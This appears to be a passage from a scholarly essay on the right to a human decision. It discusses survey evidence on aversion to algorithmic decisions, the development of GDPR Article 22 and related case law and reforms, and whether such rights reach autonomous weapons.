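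These figures are not strictly comparable with those for parole and drones, because the questions were about fairness rather than permission. In the university study, some employees read that the process would consider quantities such as hours worked, and others read that it would consider qualities such as leadership and potential for growth. This made more difference than replacing the team with an algorithm (*d* = 0.18), and people disliked the emphasis on quantities whether humans or a computer applied it. Employees would probably also make Heyns's complaint about reducing people to data against a human manager who judged them by such quantities.

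In the smaller study, participants assumed that the algorithm would consider more factors than the managers but pay less attention to attitude and leadership. This worry is largely about missing information, so a system that read every reference and appraisal might resolve it. Telling people that the algorithm considered leadership was not enough, since the university employees still rated the algorithm slightly lower when they read this.

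People express the complaint more forcefully when they can use their own words. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about computers that refused a loan, denied a promotion, raised a car insurance premium, froze a bank account or removed a passenger from an overbooked flight. The title is a quotation from one of them. Others were content with a refusal if the computer told the applicant what he could change, such as asking for a smaller loan. Almost everyone thought the airline's decisions very unfair, although missing a flight is usually a smaller loss than missing a promotion. But all the decisions went against the person and no human made any of them, so the interviews don't show whether an airline employee who chose the same passenger would have seemed fairer.

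Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States on topics including job screening, credit scores, policing and stroke diagnosis. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and bad at moral ones. They also valued what the researchers call negotiability, which means being able to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. This is close to what Asaro wants from due process, but participants wanted it in ordinary life. Yet several saw no need for a human, or even an explanation, when a camera catches a driver running a red light. Participants drew the line roughly where the cash machine example suggested, at decisions that require judgement.

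One German participant worried that if every employer used the same system, someone it rejected could send a thousand applications without success. Cen and Raghavan later made a similar point about algorithms that replace many different recruiters.

### Good news from a machine

People prefer human decisions to automated ones even when the outcome is good, so they don't object to automated decisions only because they imagine losing. In the drone experiment, people rated both the colonel and the machine higher after a successful strike, but they still preferred the colonel by about the same margin. Newman and colleagues found that people thought promotions were fairer than layoffs, but did not find that the algorithm's disadvantage differed between the two.

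*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest test because it asked participants directly about dignity. The 478 North American participants imagined themselves as patients. In some stories, a health professional or an AI app examined them for a condition such as skin cancer. In others, the professional or app decided whether they would get a donated kidney or a ventilator. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how far the professional or app had treated them with dignity and respect, and how far it was treating them "as if I were an object".

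For kidneys and ventilators, the average score for feeling dehumanised was 2.62 when a human gave the patient what he needed and 3.31 when the app did. When they refused him, the scores were 3.01 for the human and 3.52 for the app. So the gap between human and app was, if anything, larger when the patient got what he needed. The American laws on health insurance require a clinician only for refusals, and this result makes that rule harder to justify by how automated decisions make patients feel.

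In diagnosis, patients rated their treatment as more respectful when a human made the decision, whatever the result. When the decision was about who would get a scarce resource, the ratings depended on whether the patient got it, and there was no statistically significant difference between a human and an app. The housing claimant is more like the patient who needs a kidney than the one who needs a diagnosis, so he may mind being refused much more than he minds that a computer made the decision. Formosa and colleagues also cite earlier research on personnel decisions, in which both the decider and the outcome affected how dignified the treatment seemed.

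The answers about being treated as an object call for some caution. An app can hardly treat anyone as anything else, so some participants may have meant their agreement as a description rather than a complaint. Binns and colleagues dropped most questions about respectful treatment from their own survey, partly because people found them hard to apply to a computer. The app's scores are also not far above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Patients may have felt slightly objectified, but that is far from the contempt that Sparrow finds in mutilating a corpse.

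### When the machine is more accurate

The Kantian objection is supposed to hold even if the machine decides better than people do. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose whether a doctor or a computer should decide about the child's surgery. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, only 7 per cent chose the computer. This share was 72 per cent when the computer's success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75 per cent. The other 28 per cent chose the doctor, despite a failure rate five times as high.

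In another version, participants read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, and each rated only one decider. This time, a success rate of 95 per cent did not detectably raise the computer's rating. Bigman and Gray take this to show how tenacious the aversion is, but the doctor's rating did not detectably rise either. People apparently did not use accuracy to judge whether a person or a machine may make the decision. They may think permission depends on the decider's role, since even a gifted passer-by is not entitled to order an operation. On that reading, most participants thought the computer was the wrong sort of decider but were still willing to use it to save more children, as the pro tanto view of Purves and colleagues would allow.

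Of 100 people asked about the surgery without any mention of success rates, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

People's aversion to machine decisions can also give way when the decision is whether to kill. Rosendorf and colleagues told 999 Americans about a UN-mandated military operation against insurgents in which the commander could send a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Most such scenarios leave the reader to guess how often each drone hits the wrong person, but the researchers varied that risk. Participants were averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted rapidly towards it when it was even slightly less likely than the remote-controlled one to misidentify its target. Telling people that officers would be responsible for any civilian deaths made no clear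 difference.

The same researchers asked follow-up questions about dignity and found only limited evidence that people who worried about it were more opposed to the weapons. This counts against the idea that a settled convention forbids killing by machine because of what such killing expresses. If people regarded the autonomous drone as they regard the mutilation of corpses, a small gain in accuracy should not have persuaded them so easily. They may still have seen something wrong with the drone but thought that the civilians' lives mattered more than the insurgent's dignity.

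A system's accuracy reassures people less when they imagine it getting their own case wrong. In workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues, participants considered systems that were right 95 per cent of the time. One participant said that 19 correct answers in 20 were enough for him without an explanation, but others immediately pictured themselves in the remaining 5 per cent, accused of something they hadn't done. Participants in the drone experiment had no such reason to identify with the insurgents, and the experiment did not survey insurgents.

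### Has the aversion weakened?

Sparrow expected that revulsion might fade as people got used to the weapons. One result from workplace decisions supports him. Participants rated how typical each method was for choosing whom to promote or lay off, giving the algorithm 38 out of 100 and managers 67. Those who rated a method as more typical also tended to think it fairer (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). Algorithms may therefore seem fairer as they become common, although people may also be more likely to call a practice typical when they approve of it.

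Recent papers still report that people are reluctant to let AI make moral decisions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about allocating kidneys in which most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, though some liked the idea of an objective machine. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports the same reluctance, but it cites research from 2016 to 2022, which mostly predates the systems that people now consult every day.

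People do seem willing to consider a machine's moral advice if it comes with reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI recommendations with reasons influenced people's answers to moral dilemmas about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while recommendations without reasons had less effect. But a person who takes a machine's advice still decides for herself. Researchers would have to ask similar people the same questions several years apart to find out whether the aversion has weakened, and none of these studies did that.

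Attitudes also vary by country. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* from Peace Research Center Prague describes an experiment that Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Respondents in China were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

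If that reflects a different convention, Sparrow has to say whose convention counts. The natural answer is that an army should go by what the people it attacks would find contemptuous. On that answer, a robot might insult a German soldier and not a Chinese one, and a government could remove its own soldiers' complaint by persuading them that being killed by a machine isn't shameful.

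## What does the right to a human decision in data protection law protect?

French legislators restricted automated decisions about people in 1978. The European Union later adopted a version of the French rule, and states on other continents have written their own. These laws give people a *right to a human decision*, meaning a right not to have a machine alone make certain decisions about them. If legislators created this right because they thought a machine's decision insults the person it concerns, they accepted something like the Kantian objection and applied it to loans and job applications. But they may only have wanted to catch mistakes and give people a hearing.

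### From Paris to Brussels

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that French officials planned to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identification number. The outcry over the project, called SAFARI, led to a law on computers, files and freedoms four years later. Under its first article, computing must not harm "human identity", human rights, privacy or freedom. The second article covered decisions that involve assessing human conduct. Courts could not base such a decision on automated processing that produced a profile of the person or his personality. Public authorities and private organisations could use such a profile, but not as their only basis.

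The rule for courts is still in force in France, slightly reworded, and is stricter than the European rules that followed. A defendant cannot waive it, and a judge may not treat the profile as even one consideration among several, whereas Eric Loomis's judge in Wisconsin could consult Loomis's risk score. The French rule covers only assessments of conduct, a limit similar to the one the cash machine example suggested. Deciding whether a claimant lied on a form involves such an assessment, but comparing his income with a threshold does not.

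The international lawyer Yuval Shany, who with Shereshevsky defended a soldier's freedom to hold fire, traces the European rule to this French law. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, he writes that the European Union adopted a version of the law in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, among other things, their work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

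The directive contained no special rule for courts, and it added exceptions. One allowed automated decisions about contracts, without any safeguards, if the person got what he had asked for. If he was refused, he was entitled to some protection, such as a chance to put his point of view. European legislators therefore distinguished approvals from refusals thirty years before California did so for health insurance.

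### The drafters' reasons

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, explained the provision in memoranda attached to its proposals of 1990 and 1992. In the first, it argued that powerful institutions deprive a person of influence over their decisions if they rely solely on his "data shadow". The provision was meant to protect his interest in taking part in decisions that matter to him. In the second, the Commission worried that an official might give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, because it looks objective, and abdicate his own responsibility. A computer could help him decide, the Commission wrote, but "human judgment must have its place". Its example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test.

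Neither argument explicitly appeals to dignity. The first comes close, since the complaint about a "data shadow" is much the same as Heyns's about noughts and ones. But the Commission's remedy was participation, which is possible even when a machine makes the decision, for instance by correcting the data or adding a document. The second argument is mostly about nominal human review. It resembles Susienka's complaint about the judge who reads out a computer's sentence without bearing its moral weight, although the Commission also feared that officials would miss the computer's mistakes.

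Other legislators have been more explicit about their reasons. Shany found that lawmakers in several countries and in international bodies have cited concerns about arbitrariness, unaccountable power, discrimination and people's inability to take part in decisions. He also found the claim that decisions without empathy, which put a data shadow in the person's place, are incompatible with human dignity. So dignity is among the official reasons, but most of the others concern faults that a better system or procedure could correct.

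The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 to replace the directive, contains even less about dignity. The paragraph of its preamble that explains the right mentions inaccurate data, errors and discrimination, but not dignity. The GDPR does refer to human dignity in a different provision, which allows member states to make special rules for employees.

### Article 22 step by step

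Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies only to decisions that have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The word "solely" in Article 22 could have let organisations evade the right through nominal review. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidelines first adopted in 2017. Under the guidelines, a decision remains solely automated unless a human with the authority and competence to change it considers the relevant data. If she does, Article 22 does not apply, even if she spends two minutes on the file and accepts the machine's output.

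A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, as the refusal of housing benefit does in the guidelines' example. Rejecting a loan or job application usually leaves the applicant's legal position unchanged, but the drafters counted both as similarly significant. The burglar's sentence falls under a separate directive on police and criminal justice, whose corresponding rule covers only adverse legal effects. Article 22 has no such limit, so read literally it protects a claimant who is granted housing benefit as well as one who is refused it. This favours a Kantian reading, since a machine recognises neither claimant as a person. The missing limit may also be loose drafting, because hardly anybody will contest a payment they wanted.

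There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The authorities read the first exception narrowly, so automation is not necessary if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive way of deciding. But they accept that it may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practically find suitable candidates without using a computer to sift out irrelevant applications. An applicant's right to have a person consider her can therefore depend on how many other people applied. That is reasonable as a rule about costs, but it would be strange as a rule about dignity, because her dignity does not depend on the number of applicants.

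If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person express his point of view, contest the decision, and get a human to intervene. If it relies on a law, that law must protect the person's interests, but Article 22 does not specify how. Someone claiming housing from the state may therefore have weaker guarantees than someone applying for a credit card. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, need the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

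In 2018 France used the exception for decisions authorised by law to let its administration automate more decisions. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, accepted this on conditions. If the person appeals, an official must decide without relying solely on the algorithm. The administration must also be able to explain to the person in detail how the system worked in their case, so it may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the administration's control. This last condition supports Robillard's idea that the people who write a rule have made the decision a machine applies, because the Council was unwilling to treat a result as the administration's own when nobody controlled the rule.

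### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted Article 22 mainly in cases about credit. The first involved SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

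In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have had to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Workday has used a similar defence in the American hiring case, describing itself as a vendor that makes no decisions.

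The Court also settled an older dispute by holding that Article 22 in principle prohibits the decisions it covers, rather than only giving people a right they may invoke. An organisation must therefore comply even if nobody complains. A Kantian should welcome this, since the duty to recognise someone as a person does not depend on his asking for it. But the judges explained the prohibition by the risks that automated processing poses to people's rights and interests, including discrimination, and did not suggest that a correct score was an affront.

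In the second case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet would not properly explain how it had assessed her. Loomis had made much the same complaint about COMPAS and lost. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step of the calculation. Dun & Bradstreet might instead tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

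If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The judges connected the explanation to the safeguards in Article 22. The customer cannot express her point of view or contest a decision effectively if she does not know how the company reached it.

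Giving a customer this kind of explanation shows her some recognition respect, because it treats her as someone who can assess reasons and act on them. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed similarly accepted a loan refusal once the computer had told them what they could change. But the Court's requirements concern the content of the explanation, which a computer could write very well. The customer would then have everything the ruling entitles her to without anyone having considered her application.

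### Treaties and the Chinese law

Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's 2018 revision of its data protection treaty, states the right differently. It says nobody should face a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". An organisation can therefore comply by considering the person's views, and the clause does not explicitly require a human decision. According to Shany, the revised treaty needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and had 31 by December 2023, 28 of them from European states.

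China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and reject such a decision if a machine made it alone. People must invoke these rights themselves, whereas the EU's prohibition binds an organisation even if nobody objects.

The African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection opened for signature in 2014 and entered into force in June 2023, after 15 states had adopted it. Its clause on automated decisions follows the 1995 directive closely but lacks the directive's list of exceptions. On paper that makes it one of the strictest versions, although it applies only to processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person. Shany observes that the right varies in which decisions it covers and how much human involvement it requires, and that it may be a ban, a right to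 opt out or a right of appeal. Legislators who adopt such different rules may well have different reasons.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has now replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, an organisation may usually let a machine make a significant decision alone, no longer needing a contract, a special law or the person's consent. It must tell the person about the decision and let him make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The British regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

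Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. These are easy to explain as protection against discrimination or intrusion, but a Kantian would not have distinguished decisions by the type of data they use. If a machine cannot recognise someone as a person, that is true whether it uses her medical history or her postcode.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone applying that test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But it allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A government could use this power to count fairly cursory reviews as meaningful if it wanted to automate quickly, or to exclude them if it wanted to be stricter.

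The EU is considering a more modest change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. The article would no longer give people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Instead, it would permit such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on consent, which are the existing exceptions to the right. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The two versions are logically very close, because both permit these decisions in the same three cases and no others, but the new wording might still affect how judges treat doubtful cases.

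The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the Commission's proposal, automating a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A human can nearly always decide a loan application, so the change would remove one of the main arguments against letting a computer decide it. The customer could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

Member states resisted part of the proposal. EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 alone (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, restored the language of a right in a later draft from May (*Digital Omnibus*, 2026). But the preamble to that draft still said that, for contracts, the fact that a human could make the decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it.

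On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which is expected in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). In June, two parliamentary committees published a joint draft report, which largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed earlier that month (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Until the three institutions agree, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains the law.

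### A prohibition or a hearing?

Suppose a bank relies on the contract exception to have a computer decide loan applications, and the computer correctly refuses a thousand of them. Every applicant may ask for a human to intervene, and thirty do. The other 970 receive only a machine's decision. Under Article 22 the bank has treated them properly, because they could have asked. That makes sense if the right guarantees a fair procedure, since most people who have a right of appeal never use it and nobody thinks the court has wronged them. On the recognition version of the Kantian objection, however, the bank has wronged all thousand applicants, and at best has made up for it in thirty cases.

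The exception for consent seems compatible with Kant's ethics, because a customer's free consent is a good reason to think that a lender has not treated her as a mere means. If she chooses an online lender because it answers within a minute, she has made the automated decision part of her own plan. Kant would not let a condemned man escape his punishment by agreeing to dangerous experiments, but his concern there was what a court owes the public, and a bank does not administer justice. The GDPR requires consent to be free, and its drafters doubted that people can usually give free consent to a public authority.

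The exception for decisions authorised by law is much harder to reconcile with a Kantian reading. A government can subject the housing claimant to an automated decision without asking him, as long as its law contains suitable safeguards. If such decisions violated dignity in Kant's sense, a parliament could not make them acceptable by passing a law, just as it could not make torture acceptable. Of these European provisions, only the French rule for courts looks like a flat prohibition, and it covers a narrow class of decisions.

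The discretion version of the objection fits Article 22 much better, because the article's safeguards for automated decisions based on contract or consent resemble the due process that Asaro wants. Because these safeguards apply after the decision, they would be useless on a battlefield, but they are usually adequate for decisions about loans.

Yet a guarantee of fair procedure does not obviously require a human. If the applicant only needs her argument heard and the decision corrected, a second AI system could do that. The drafters gave her a right to *human* intervention. A Kantian could take this as a sign that they thought people owe one another an answer in person. But it is at least as likely that in 2016, when no computer could reliably understand a letter of complaint, the drafters could not imagine one doing so. That explanation is weaker for legislators who kept the requirement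 in 2025, though they may have kept it from habit or because they still distrust AI systems.

Article 22 combines human attention with a hearing, but two of the newer rules separate them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets British police withhold the usual safeguards for automated decisions if, for example, these would obstruct an investigation. The police must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never learn that a machine decided about him, so he has no hearing, but a person does consider his case. Convention 108+ instead protects a person's chance to be heard without clearly guaranteeing a human decision-maker. The British rule is preferable on the recognition version, and the treaty on the discretion version. Both count as forms of the right to a human decision, which suggests that legislators have never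 quite settled what the right is for.

### Is the right justified?

The American law professor Aziz Huq made the best-known case against the right in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020). He examined four justifications for it: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in participating and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individualised enough, and that they harm people other than those being decided about. He concluded that none supports a general right. Machines often predict better than people, and human officials also generalise and give poor reasons. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that is accurate and respects due process, privacy and equality.

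In statistics, a score is well calibrated if its predictions come true as often as it implies. For a credit score *s* that gives the probability of default, this means

P(default | score = *s*) = *s*.

If a credit model is well calibrated, about 20 per cent of the people it gives a 20 per cent chance of defaulting should default. Huq's right includes more than calibration, but even this narrow definition shows that his proposal suits lending better than hiring or sentencing. A borrower benefits from a calibrated score and loses little if no human calculated it. But the model in the hiring example could have been well calibrated and still have failed the 20 rejected applicants who would have stayed. The proposal fits criminal sentences even less well, since nothing will happen later to show whether the burglar deserved 20 months or 24. If she objects that nobody has judged her conduct, a better-calibrated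 program does not answer her objection.

In "The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law" (2023), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complains that debates about AI judges concentrate on whether their decisions conform to the law and neglect the process. He says the process should provide an explainable decision, somebody answerable for it, and reciprocity between those who judge and those they judge. The idea of reciprocity resembles Darwall's point that the same rule against burglary binds the judge and the burglar.

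Tasioulas treats these considerations as reasons against replacing a judge with a machine that other reasons could outweigh, much as Purves and colleagues treat theirs. They are also stronger for some decisions than for others. A bank that refuses a loan does not claim authority to judge the applicant's conduct under a law they share, so she loses little reciprocity if its computer refuses her. His defence therefore supports a human decision in court better than it supports the wide right in Article 22. French legislators drew a similar distinction in 1978 when they set a stricter rule for courts than for everyone else.

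Linda Eggert's "Autonomised Harming" (2023), which is about weapons and self-driving cars, suggests another possible foundation for the right to a human decision. She points out that we judge whether one agent may harm another by considering their rights and duties. An artificial agent has neither, so it is unclear how such judgements apply to it. The same difficulty arises whenever a machine imposes a burden that somebody needs authority to impose, but less clearly when a company declines to do business with a person.

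In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, the international lawyer Shany (2023) asks how new human rights have gained recognition. He finds that their supporters usually offered moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and evidence of broad political support. In a shorter version of his argument, he adds that a human right must be universal and inalienable and must impose obligations on states. He thinks the right to a human decision is well on its way to meeting these standards, although its supporters have rarely appealed to broad political support. He also thinks the right would be new, because it is hard to derive from existing ones such as privacy or due process.

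Shany describes his criteria as mostly descriptive, so his conclusion does not contradict Huq's: a right can be gaining recognition without being well justified. The two do disagree about due process. If the right to a human decision protected only fair procedure, the existing right to due process could have provided most of that protection, and a new human right would add little. Shany's claim that a new right is needed makes more sense if the right also protects dignity. The consent exception does not disqualify the right from being inalienable, because people may still be able to waive an inalienable right in a particular case, as defendants do when they give up a jury.

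In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl considers the aims behind the right, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting individual dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them. He doubts that a right that depends on keeping a human in the loop can still serve its purpose now that decisions draw on so many variables.

A Kantian can accept much of Adams-Prassl's argument, because a legal right can fail to protect dignity even if dignity is worth protecting. She could reply that Article 22 is not a fair test of her view, because its exceptions permit most of what she objects to and its safeguards depend on people knowing about them. But if Adams-Prassl is right, the Kantian cannot use the existing law as a model for respecting people subjected to automated decisions, and needs to propose another.

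Adams-Prassl would replace the general right with ways of involving people "before, after, and above the loop". In earlier work on algorithmic management, he and his colleagues used these terms for consulting workers before an employer introduces a system, letting a person review its decisions afterwards, and assessing the effects of the system as a whole. Consultation would have some value for a Kantian, because Kant thought of rational beings as helping to make the moral laws that bind them. If a tenants' group had helped to set the conditions for housing benefit, it would have exercised that capacity, and the computer would be applying rules the claimants had partly made. The burglar would gain less from consultation, because asking the public about a sentencing program would not mean that anyone had considered what she did.

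## Do the rights in data protection law reach weapons?

The Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract by a computer can demand an explanation, and many people who are refused a loan can ask for a human to review the decision. A man selected by a computer for a missile strike can do neither. Europe's main laws on data and AI exclude national security, defence or both. If people have a right to a human decision because of their dignity, these exclusions seem backwards, since they remove the right where people have most to lose.

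### Why the laws stop short of defence

The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, so the EU's legislators had no power to regulate it. Article 2(2)(b) of the GDPR, cited in Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), also excludes what member states do under the EU's common foreign and security policy, including defence.

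Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators added this in the final stages of their talks. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, repeats the exemption for national security and adds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

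The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention has two exclusions. Under Article 3(2), states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though the European Commission (2025) explains that these activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever type of entity does the work, so it can cover private companies. The second exclusion is national defence, which the convention does not cover at all because the Council's founding Statute keeps defence outside the organisation's remit.

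Most of these reasons concern who may legislate, so they don't imply that EU legislators decided soldiers lack rights. Only the AI Act's drafters gave a reason on the merits, and it would be a good one if international law gave the target comparable protection. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017) found that no rule of international law specifically restricted autonomy in weapons, and Human Rights Watch was still calling for a treaty in June 2026. The law of war protects civilians from attack, but it doesn't entitle a lawful target to have anyone consider his case.

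The exclusions are also less clear-cut than they look. Because of the word "exclusively", the AI Act applies to a system that both the army and the police use. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius warns that civilian and military AI are becoming harder to tell apart. Verfassungsblog adds that case law limits the GDPR's exclusion of national security. In 2020, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when a government ordered telephone companies to pass customers' data to its intelligence agencies.

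Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's revised data protection treaty, by contrast covers defence but lets states restrict people's rights. Brehm, who studied the draft, points out that any restriction must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. So at least one data protection treaty reaches weapons in principle. But the relevant right is to have one's views taken into consideration, and an army can hardly consult an enemy soldier before firing at him.

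### "A mere object" in German law

Germany's constitution of 1949 begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the lawyer Günter Dürig, drawing on Kant, proposed that the state violates a person's dignity when it degrades him to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court has applied this "object formula" both to killing and to personal data. Its rulings are strong precedent for arguing that the objection to autonomous weapons and the right to a human decision have the same foundation.

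The first data case, in 1969, was about the microcensus, a compulsory survey of a sample of households. A woman had refused to answer questions about holiday trips, and the local court dealing with her fine asked the Constitutional Court whether the questions were lawful. The judges held that the state may not register and catalogue a person's whole personality, even for anonymous statistics, because that would treat him as a thing to be inventoried. But they upheld the questions, since holiday trips were not in the innermost part of her life.

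In 1983 the same court considered a national census that many Germans planned to boycott. The judges accepted most of the questionnaire but struck down rules that let local authorities use the answers to correct their registers of residents. They also recognised a right to "informational self-determination", under which each person in principle decides who may use his data and for what. They thought computers had made this right necessary because officials could now combine separate pieces of information into a profile, and somebody who doesn't know what officials know about him may hesitate to go to a protest.

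The 2006 ruling on hijacked airliners, which Heyns cites, concerned killing. The judges reasoned that the passengers and crew would be helpless, and that the state would be treating them as mere objects of its rescue operation if it shot them down to save people on the ground. It made no difference that they would probably have died within minutes anyway. The judges viewed a plane carrying only hijackers differently, because a hijacker has created the danger and can end it by giving up. They reasoned that holding him to the consequences of his own choices treats him as a subject.

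Seven weeks later the court ruled on data again. Brehm describes the case, in which German police searched large databases for terrorist "sleepers" after the attacks of September 2001, using criteria such as age, sex, faith and country of birth. The search affected between 200,000 and 300,000 people. The judges held that it required a concrete threat, not just a general fear of terrorism. They thought automation made the intrusion more serious, because computers could process so much data so quickly.

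These rulings share the idea that the state may not treat a person as something wholly at its disposal, whether by taking his life or by compiling a complete record of his habits. But the judges drew very different rules from it. The state may not kill the passengers however many lives on the ground that would save, whereas it may collect personal data, short of a complete record, if a law permits it and the public interest is strong enough. In a 1970 wiretapping case, the court warned that the formula only indicates a direction, because people are often objects of the law in the sense that they must comply whether it suits them or not.

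So the formula expresses one principle, but a thin one, and it does not settle what a machine's involvement adds. A minister would have given the order to shoot down the airliner. In the data cases, computers mattered because of what officials could learn with them, and nobody complained that a computer had made the decision. The rulings support Heyns's view that people can reduce one another to objects without any machine. They offer less to the enemy soldier, who poses a threat himself and is not killed as a means of rescuing somebody else. He resembles the hijacker more than the passenger, although a conscript has much less choice about being there than a hijacker does.

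### Taking data rights to the battlefield

Brehm, then a researcher at the Geneva Academy, made the most detailed attempt to join the two debates. She starts from the fact that the law of war lets armies act on categories, while human rights law usually requires a reason specific to the person. For example, an army may intern every enemy soldier it captures simply because he is one, but it must in principle decide about each civilian separately. Human rights law governs policing, and it also applies to soldiers in wartime except where the law of war displaces it. Brehm concludes that human rights law permits very little use of autonomous weapons outside combat.

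Brehm then turns from the results of a decision to how people reach it, drawing on data protection law. She cites the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and a European ruling in favour of a Russian human rights activist against whom the police had taken measures because his name was in a surveillance database. She also quotes a complaint in an expert report for the Council of Europe that profiling exposes a person to a prediction based on the behaviour of strangers. Job applicants make the same complaint, and Brehm applies it to weapons that would pick out people whose "pattern of life" resembles a fighter's.

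The comparison is apt, but it does not show that the objection is specific to machines. American drone crews have carried out "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, and Brehm discusses the criticism of those strikes too. If such a strike is wrong because the crew knew only the pattern, replacing the crew with a computer does not make that particular wrong any worse.

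Brehm's second argument concerns what she calls "calculated blindness". An autonomous weapon matches people to a profile with some probability, so whoever sets it up must decide how many false matches to tolerate. Brehm thinks that accepting a percentage of wrong targets in advance differs from allowing for the inaccuracy of artillery. The difference is not obvious, since an officer who orders shelling also knows roughly how widely the shells will scatter. The objection to tolerating errors also wouldn't apply to a weapon that made no errors. Such a weapon would still be blind to individual circumstances, and Brehm, like Heyns, compares this blindness with the mandatory death penalty.

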